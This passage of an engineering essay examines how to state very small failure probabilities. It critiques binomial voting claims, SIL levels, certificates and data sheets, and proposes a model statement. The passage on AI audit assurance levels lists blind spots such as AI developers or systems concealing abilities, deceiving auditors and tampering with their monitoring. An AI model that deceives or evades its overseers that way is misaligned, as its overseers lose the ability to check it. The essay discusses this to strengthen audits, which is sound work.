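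A majority of 13 independent runs is wrong if at least seven runs are wrong. The binomial formula from Pai's example, with 13 runs instead of 12 images and p = 0.05, gives about 1.0 error per million, while Patel and colleagues report 3.4. They explain in their appendix that their error figures follow from this formula, and they don't state how many actions they tested. Demonstrating a rate of 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 actions without an error. Their headline result therefore appears to be an inaccurate calculation rather than a measurement.

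The rule for adding runs causes a further problem. In the published algorithm, three matching answers out of five end the vote, so if three of the first five runs make the same mistake, the system accepts it without calling the other eight. The formula counts every wrong majority as an error and gives 1,160 errors per million for five runs. The real rate would be lower if wrong answers seldom match. But Patel and colleagues also say that 3–2 votes lead to more runs, so it is unclear which rule their system followed.

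They do consider what happens if the runs don't fail independently. In their model, with probability ρ all the runs are right or wrong together, and otherwise they are independent:

chance of error ≤ (1 − ρ) × (chance if independent) + ρ × p

They report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. Putting this into their own formula gives

0.92 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.08 × 0.05 ≈ 4 × 10⁻³

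or about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Patel and colleagues conclude that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.99, but they seem to have made a mistake in rearranging the formula. For 13 runs, the highest correlation that still allows 3.4 errors per million is about 0.00005. Their test also used only three models, so at least five of the 13 runs must come from the same one, and they report higher correlations between runs of a single model.

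Bhardwaj and colleagues measured shared failures directly. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data, which covered 18,000 tasks. In each task, one AI agent (a model with a particular job) passed its work to another. When both agents ran mistral-small-24b, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. At least one agent failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90%.

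Some of that overlap may arise because the second agent received bad work from the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested a design closer to voting, with three agents working on the same task without seeing each other's answers. When two agents used the same model, both still failed on 83% to 85% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When the two agents used models from different companies, the overlap fell to about 64%. Using a different model clearly helped, but choosing one from a different company made no consistent further difference.

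If three agents each fail 39% of the time and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them fails 33.8% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate that shared failures would raise this to about 37%, although their data are also consistent with other values. On that estimate, voting would reduce the failure rate by about two percentage points instead of five.

These results don't settle how well voting works at low error rates. The main experiment used small models on tasks they often failed, and the settings allowed little random variation between runs. Patel and colleagues used more variation, which should make runs of the same model less alike. The overlap could also be smaller among better models, since each has fewer failures to share.

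In one of the smaller tests, grok-4.5 passed its work to mistral-small-24b. Grok-4.5 failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, and mistral-small-24b failed on the same 33 and 80 others. If the failures were independent, both models would have failed on only about two tasks, so the joint failures were about 17 times the expected number. However, mistral-small-24b may have failed because of grok-4.5's mistakes, so this test doesn't show how often the two models would make the same mistake when working separately.

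The correlations between pairs of components aren't enough to calculate the result of a vote among them. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates matched a standard statistical model, but whose chance of all succeeding together did not. A 95% lower limit for that chance, calculated from the fitted model, should be no higher than the true value in 95% of trials. This held in 36% of trials with 250 observations and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the limit more precise but left it centred on the wrong value.

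The safest approach is to run the complete voting system on realistic tasks and count how often it gives the wrong answer. This takes as many tasks as testing any other system with the same target. Voting may still be worth using, because it can remove occasional errors with modest extra computation, but the binomial formula can't replace the test.

### What the safety documents allow

IEC 61508 contains little about systems like these. Braband and Schäbe point to a table in the software part of the 2010 edition that does not recommend artificial intelligence for fault correction at SIL 2, SIL 3 or SIL 4. The accompanying explanation concerns AI that predicts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance. Braband and Schäbe interpret the restriction as not covering a network whose normal function is to recognize signs, and argue that assessors could accept such a network if its behaviour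 is statistically predictable. As of 2020, they knew of no complete, published safety argument for any AI application.

In aviation, failure-probability calculations normally cover only hardware, but Pai also includes the sign detector's errors. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning proposes linking safety targets to a model's measured performance, but according to Pai it doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. When he wrote in 2025, industry committees were working on a standard but had not published it.

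Braband and Schäbe discuss a draft of UL 4600, which calls for developers of self-driving vehicles to provide a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The draft specifies what the argument must cover but not how to make it, and states that a vehicle can conform to the standard without being safe.

Braband and Schäbe see two ways to avoid a full safety assessment of the AI. One is to use it only where its mistakes can't hurt anyone. The other is to add a simple conventional system that has the required SIL, checks every potentially dangerous decision and blocks the unsafe ones. For example, an AI program could choose how a robot arm moves while a separate circuit cuts the power if the arm goes too fast. Safety then depends entirely on the circuit, and the AI's error rate doesn't have to meet any band.

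The number of outputs still matters, because every dangerous decision is a demand on the circuit. If the AI makes 1,000 decisions an hour and one in 10,000 would move the arm too fast, the circuit has to act about once every ten hours. That is far too often for a low-demand function, so engineers would have to judge the circuit by its PFH rather than its PFD. If each demand were independent, a circuit with a PFD of 10⁻⁴, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, would let through about 10⁻⁵ dangerous movements an hour, which is too many even for SIL 1.

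## How should a tiered scheme state the limits of its resolution?

An engineer choosing the safety circuit for that robot arm can't tell from the circuit's SIL alone whether it is good enough, because the number of dangerous movements also depends on how often the AI commands one. Manufacturers often publish a failure rate that would help, but not always on the certificate.

### What manufacturers publish beside the level

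IEC 61508 doesn't require certificates. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) points out that anyone can issue one, in any form, covering as little as a few clauses of the standard. The guide's minimum contents for a certificate include the highest SIL the product can support, the hardware and software versions, the safety functions assessed and the limits of the assessment, but no failure rate. If a certificate does give a failure rate, that rate may describe only the best case. Some products have many possible configurations and can support a high SIL in one but no SIL in another.

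The standard requires a safety manual. Under the guide, the manual should give a failure rate for each way the hardware can fail, the range over which that rate may vary, the source of the data, and the operating conditions, test interval and service life that the figures are based on. It gives no failure rates for software, which may be a buyer's main worry, and covers interfaces, installation and the developers' assumptions instead.

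Pepperl+Fuchs' *FMEDA* (2012), a failure analysis of a module that repeats a sensor's resistance reading, identifies the circuit diagram by number and date and takes its failure rates from a Siemens standard. An assessor with the same diagram and data could repeat the calculation.

A data sheet from the automation company B&R puts the number and the level side by side for a relay module:

| | One relay channel | Two channels in series |
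|---|---|---|
| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | Below 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | Below 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Band containing that limit | SIL 2 | SIL 4 |
| Level the manufacturer claims | SIL 1 | SIL 3 |

In both columns, the number alone would meet a stricter level than the one claimed, presumably because a SIL also has other requirements. An engineer who knew only "SIL 3" would have to allow for up to 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, almost 19 times the published limit.

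The same data sheet lists the wireless safety link's rate as below 10⁻¹⁴ times the number of packets per hour. At 100 packets a second, that limit is 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, two-thirds of what the two relay channels contribute. For the wired link, it lists only "Negligible". That is probably true of one link, but an engineer with 10,000 links can't calculate their combined rate without a number.

### Levels for AI audits

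*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. An AAL grades how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, and an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor. No AAL corresponds to a failure probability.

| Level | Typical audit | Examples of what it can't detect |
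|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks, mostly testing one system from outside | Abilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months, with internal documents and staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to the models | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditor's monitoring |
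| AAL-4 | Continuous, with checks on the hardware itself | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027.

The last column is the most useful here because it lists the blind spots of each level. The SIL table has nothing like it. Audit reports would also have to describe their scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them.

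The proposal is less helpful about rare failures. Its sample conclusion for AAL-1 is that auditors with three weeks and outside access "found no evidence" that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This conclusion includes the method and duration, but not the number of attempts. If the auditors had made 3,000 independent attempts and none had succeeded, they could have added that the success rate for attempts of that kind was below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

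### Four ways to report 10⁻¹⁵

Suppose that a checker makes a billion assertions a day, and that a calculation puts the probability of a wrong one at 10⁻¹⁵. The expected number of wrong assertions is then 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in about 2,700 years. A reader who has to work this out from a published label would get very different answers, depending on the kind of label:

| Method | What the reader sees | Wrong assertions per year that it implies |
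|---|---|---|
| Stricter levels, continuing the hourly column | SIL 10 | 9 × 10⁻¹² to 9 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Stricter levels, continuing the per-demand column | SIL 14 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.7 × 10⁻³ |
| Logarithmic scale | 49.8 bits per assertion | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Number beside the level | 10⁻¹⁵ per assertion | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Detection limit | Below 10⁻⁹ per assertion, not resolved | Up to 365 |

Adding a stricter level called "SIL 10" would be wrong here because the number comes from treating a probability per assertion as a rate per hour. The checker's true hourly rate is about 4.2 × 10⁻⁸, which falls in the existing SIL 3 band. "SIL 14" uses a more suitable unit, but each new level would need its own development requirements, and it is hard to say what a SIL 14 team would do differently from a SIL 4 team.

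Adding levels to a scheme can also change a product's grade when the product hasn't changed. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, acknowledge this problem in their own scheme, which gives an audit three grades for independence and uses the lowest as the overall grade. Splitting one level in two can change the overall grade of an unchanged audit.

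A tiered scheme can express small error probabilities on a logarithmic scale, in bits, where n bits means a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. Cryptographers commonly use the same scale for the strength of a system, where n bits means that an attacker needs about 2ⁿ steps to break it. The scale has no lowest band, and multiplying a probability by the exposure becomes subtracting bits. OPC Foundation's *System requirements (SafetyProvider and SafetyConsumer)*, part of the specification for its safety layer, has machines use identifiers with at least 96 random bits. Two given identifiers match with a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁶, which the specification treats as negligible even at SIL 4. A million machines form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, or about 2³⁹, so the chance that any two share an identifier is at most about 2⁻⁵⁷ (96 − 39 = 57 bits), or 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

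The weakness is that the figure "96 bits" is the same whether or not the program works. The OPC Foundation warns that probably nobody has validated the usual random number generators for safety, and that a programming mistake could make the identifiers less random. It therefore has designers scramble the generator's output together with the time and a unique domain name. A one-in-a-thousand doubt about whether a 128-bit checksum program works reduces the worst-case bound before any testing to about 10 bits.

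Readers may also wrongly add bits when combining components. A system that fails when either of two 50-bit components fails has 49 bits, not 100.

A scheme can give a failure figure beside the level, which keeps the level for what it does well and lets engineers add the rates. The OPC Foundation already does this for its safety messages. At the strictest setting, suitable for up to SIL 4, a connection's PFD over 20 years is below 8 × 10⁻⁸, over a hundred times smaller than the floor of the SIL 4 band. Suppliers have to print the figure in the safety manual. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *OPC UA Safety Specification* also states that the SIL of the finished system depends on the device that runs the protocol, including its protection against software faults.

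A bare number can still mislead, because readers can't tell whether 10⁻¹⁵ came from a formula or a test. Only a formula is realistic for the checker, since a test at a billion assertions a day would take 8,200 years.

The label "below 10⁻⁹, not resolved" works like a detection limit in chemistry. When a laboratory can't distinguish a trace of lead in a water sample from none, it typically reports "less than" the smallest amount its method can detect, rather than zero. The label avoids claiming to resolve small differences, but for this checker it hides the difference between one failure a day and one in 2,700 years.

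The analogy breaks down in one respect, because a laboratory's limit describes its own method, whereas the floor in IEC 61508 doesn't depend on what anyone has tested. Engineers who reported "below 10⁻⁹" after three million failure-free assertions would be claiming a failure probability a thousand times lower than the test supports. The published limit therefore has to come from the evidence for the particular product, not from the lowest value in the table.

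### When a claim is unresolved

Whether a limit of 10⁻⁹ is good enough depends on the requirement. In *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a method for deciding whether an AI system may operate, evaluators set the highest tolerable failure rate before they run the test. They may call the claim "Supported" only if the upper confidence limit is at or below that rate. They call it "Refuted" if the evidence shows a violation and "Unresolved" if the evidence is inadequate.

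Srivastava's invented example is an AI agent that handles refunds. Evaluators repeatedly force it to attempt refunds above its limit, to test the claim that at most 10% of these attempts succeed, which is the most they will tolerate. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper limit on the success rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The developers then add a separate check on the server. None of 60 further attempts succeeds, which lowers the upper limit to 6% and supports the claim. Had the evaluators been allowed to set the threshold after the first test, they could have picked 14% and counted it as a pass.

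An unresolved claim doesn't count as safe. Srivastava's rules prohibit full deployment of a system while a claim linked to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved, but may allow a restricted trial if a proven control blocks the harm. The rules are a proposal, and Srivastava says nobody has tested whether they improve decisions.

A laboratory result of "not detected" implies that the amount is small, but "unresolved" does not imply that a failure probability is small. A clear report would give both the upper bound and the requirement that remains unresolved, for example "below 10⁻⁹; unresolved against a requirement of 10⁻¹²".

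### What the statement should contain

No single scheme asks for everything a reader needs, but most of the items appear in at least one:

| Item | Why the reader needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unit, and what counts as a failure | For the checker, a rate per hour is 42 million times the probability per assertion | Srivastava |
| Smallest probability the evidence can show, and why | It separates a limit of the test from a property of the product | Inference from the blind spots in Brundage and colleagues |
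| Upper bound and confidence level | Zero failures in a test doesn't mean a failure rate of zero | Srivastava |
| Kind of evidence, and who produced it | Calculations, tests and operating records go wrong in different ways | The 61508 Association; Srivastava |
| Assumed exposure | The same probability can be negligible or intolerable | B&R; Srivastava |
| Expected failures over that exposure | An owner can compare it with what is tolerable | Inference by multiplication |
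| Assumptions about dependence | Shared causes can dominate the result | Srivastava |
| What the evidence leaves out | An accurate record may cover only part of the system's use | Ghanem and Al-Bander |
| Conditions that void the claim | Software, inputs and use all change | Brundage and colleagues; Srivastava |

Srivastava suggests giving a range for the probability that two controls fail together, unless someone has shown that they fail independently. If one control fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, both could fail together anywhere from 0% to 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates assumes independence and gives 2%, which could be a fifth of the true rate.

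Omissions are easy to overlook because the evidence may be accurate about what it covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an operator that took digital fingerprints of pages at 3,413 public addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the content. For 74 of these, the reading had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the program's limit. Each fingerprint was correct for the part the program had read, and a digital signature would only have confirmed this. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what it sampled and what it excluded. The 1,352 empty replies in the tests by Bhardwaj and colleagues are one such exclusion.

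The same fault would be dangerous in the checksum program that compares files. If the program read only the first 8 megabytes, it would report a match for any two longer files that differ only after that point. Billions of tests with random files would not reveal the fault, because random files almost always differ near the beginning.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also want auditors to report their false-alarm rate along with their detection rate, since an auditor who flags everything will detect every fault. Similarly, a comparison program that always answered "different" would never report a false match.

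### A sample statement

Suppose that the checker is this comparison program, that it makes a billion comparisons a day, and that its owner will tolerate one false match in ten years. With invented test results, a complete statement might read:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Product | File comparison program, version 4.2, for files of up to 8 megabytes |
| Failure | The program reports two different files as identical |
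| Unit | Probability per comparison of two different files |
| Level | No SIL claimed |
| Requirement, fixed before the test | At most 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ per comparison, or one false match in ten years |
| Calculated probability | Below 10⁻¹⁵, if the program works as designed and nobody has built files to match |
| Test result | No false match in 3 billion comparisons; upper limit 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence |
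| Smallest probability the test can show | 10⁻⁹, because the test ended after 3 billion comparisons |
| Status from the test alone | Below 10⁻⁹; unresolved against the requirement |
| Who ran the test | A separate team in the developer's company |
| What the test covered | Random files of all permitted sizes, half of the pairs differing only in the last byte; no files built to match |
| Opposite error | No identical pair reported as different in a further 3 million comparisons; upper limit 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence |
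| Assumed exposure | 1 billion comparisons a day, all of different files |
| Expected false matches per year | Below 0.0004 from the calculation; up to 365 from the test alone |
| Dependence | The upper limits assume independent test cases. The expected numbers don't assume independence, and one fault could cause many false matches on the same day |
| Void if | The program or its checksum library changes; outsiders can supply files; files exceed 8 megabytes; use exceeds 2 billion comparisons a day; 12 months pass |

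The two figures for expected false matches differ by a factor of a million, and the owner has to decide how to handle the gap. Showing a false-match probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ at 95% confidence through more testing would take about 30 years at a billion comparisons a day.

The owner could also combine the calculation with the test. If the engineers were 99.9% confident in the calculation before the test, the method of Bishop and colleagues gives a worst-case probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹³ that the next comparison is a false match. That amounts to 0.045 expected false matches a year, which would meet the requirement. But the 99.9% is a judgement, so the combined figure should be labelled as such on its own line and should not replace the test result.

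### Objections to publishing the number

Some engineers would object that extra digits suggest knowledge nobody has. The 61508 Association says that equipment failure rates are predictable only to within an order of magnitude, and that quoting them to two or three decimal places is inappropriate or even misleading. ISO attributes differences between methods of calculating PFH partly to unavoidable simplifications in each method. This is a good argument for writing "below 10⁻⁸" instead of "5.4 × 10⁻⁹". It is a weaker argument for giving only the level, because the level doesn't distinguish a result of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻¹⁵, which is six orders of magnitude smaller.

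The objection is stronger for the comparison program's calculated 10⁻¹⁵, because an undiscovered fault could make that figure wrong by ten orders of magnitude or more. Rounding can't convey that much uncertainty, so the sample gives the test's upper limit beside the calculation.

Levels also direct engineering effort, and publishing a number could weaken that role. A SIL determines which methods a development team should use, and an AAL determines how deeply an auditor should look. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, so the choice of level has practical consequences that an error rate doesn't measure. They also warn that people who have to meet a metric tend to optimize the metric instead of the outcome behind it. If buyers compared products by PFH, a manufacturer might spend money reducing the calculated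 hardware failure rate when the software needed more work.

Printing both the number and the level avoids part of this problem. B&R claims only SIL 3 for a pair of relays, even though the pair's PFH is in the SIL 4 band. Buyers might still focus more on the number, and none of these proposals includes evidence about how people use such statements.

The hardest objection to answer is that exposure changes after certification. If the comparison program's traffic grew tenfold, its calculated hourly failure rate would move from the SIL 3 band to the SIL 2 band without any change to the program.

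For its wireless link, B&R publishes the rate per packet and lets each customer multiply it by the number of packets they send. This suits a manufacturer that can't know how customers will use the product, though it relies on them to redo the calculation when their use changes. A company that runs the program itself can count the comparisons and withdraw the claim when the count exceeds the stated limit. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

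Changes to the system are harder to count than comparisons. Srivastava has evaluators record which components each piece of evidence depends on. By default, a major change to an AI model invalidates the evidence that depends critically on that model, while a small correction requires only a review. But many small corrections can add up to a large change. The method doesn't model this, and Srivastava lets each organization set a limit.

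Traffic growth also limits how much reassurance a good record can give. After a year without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the expected number of failures in the next year is three if traffic stays the same and thirty if it grows tenfold.
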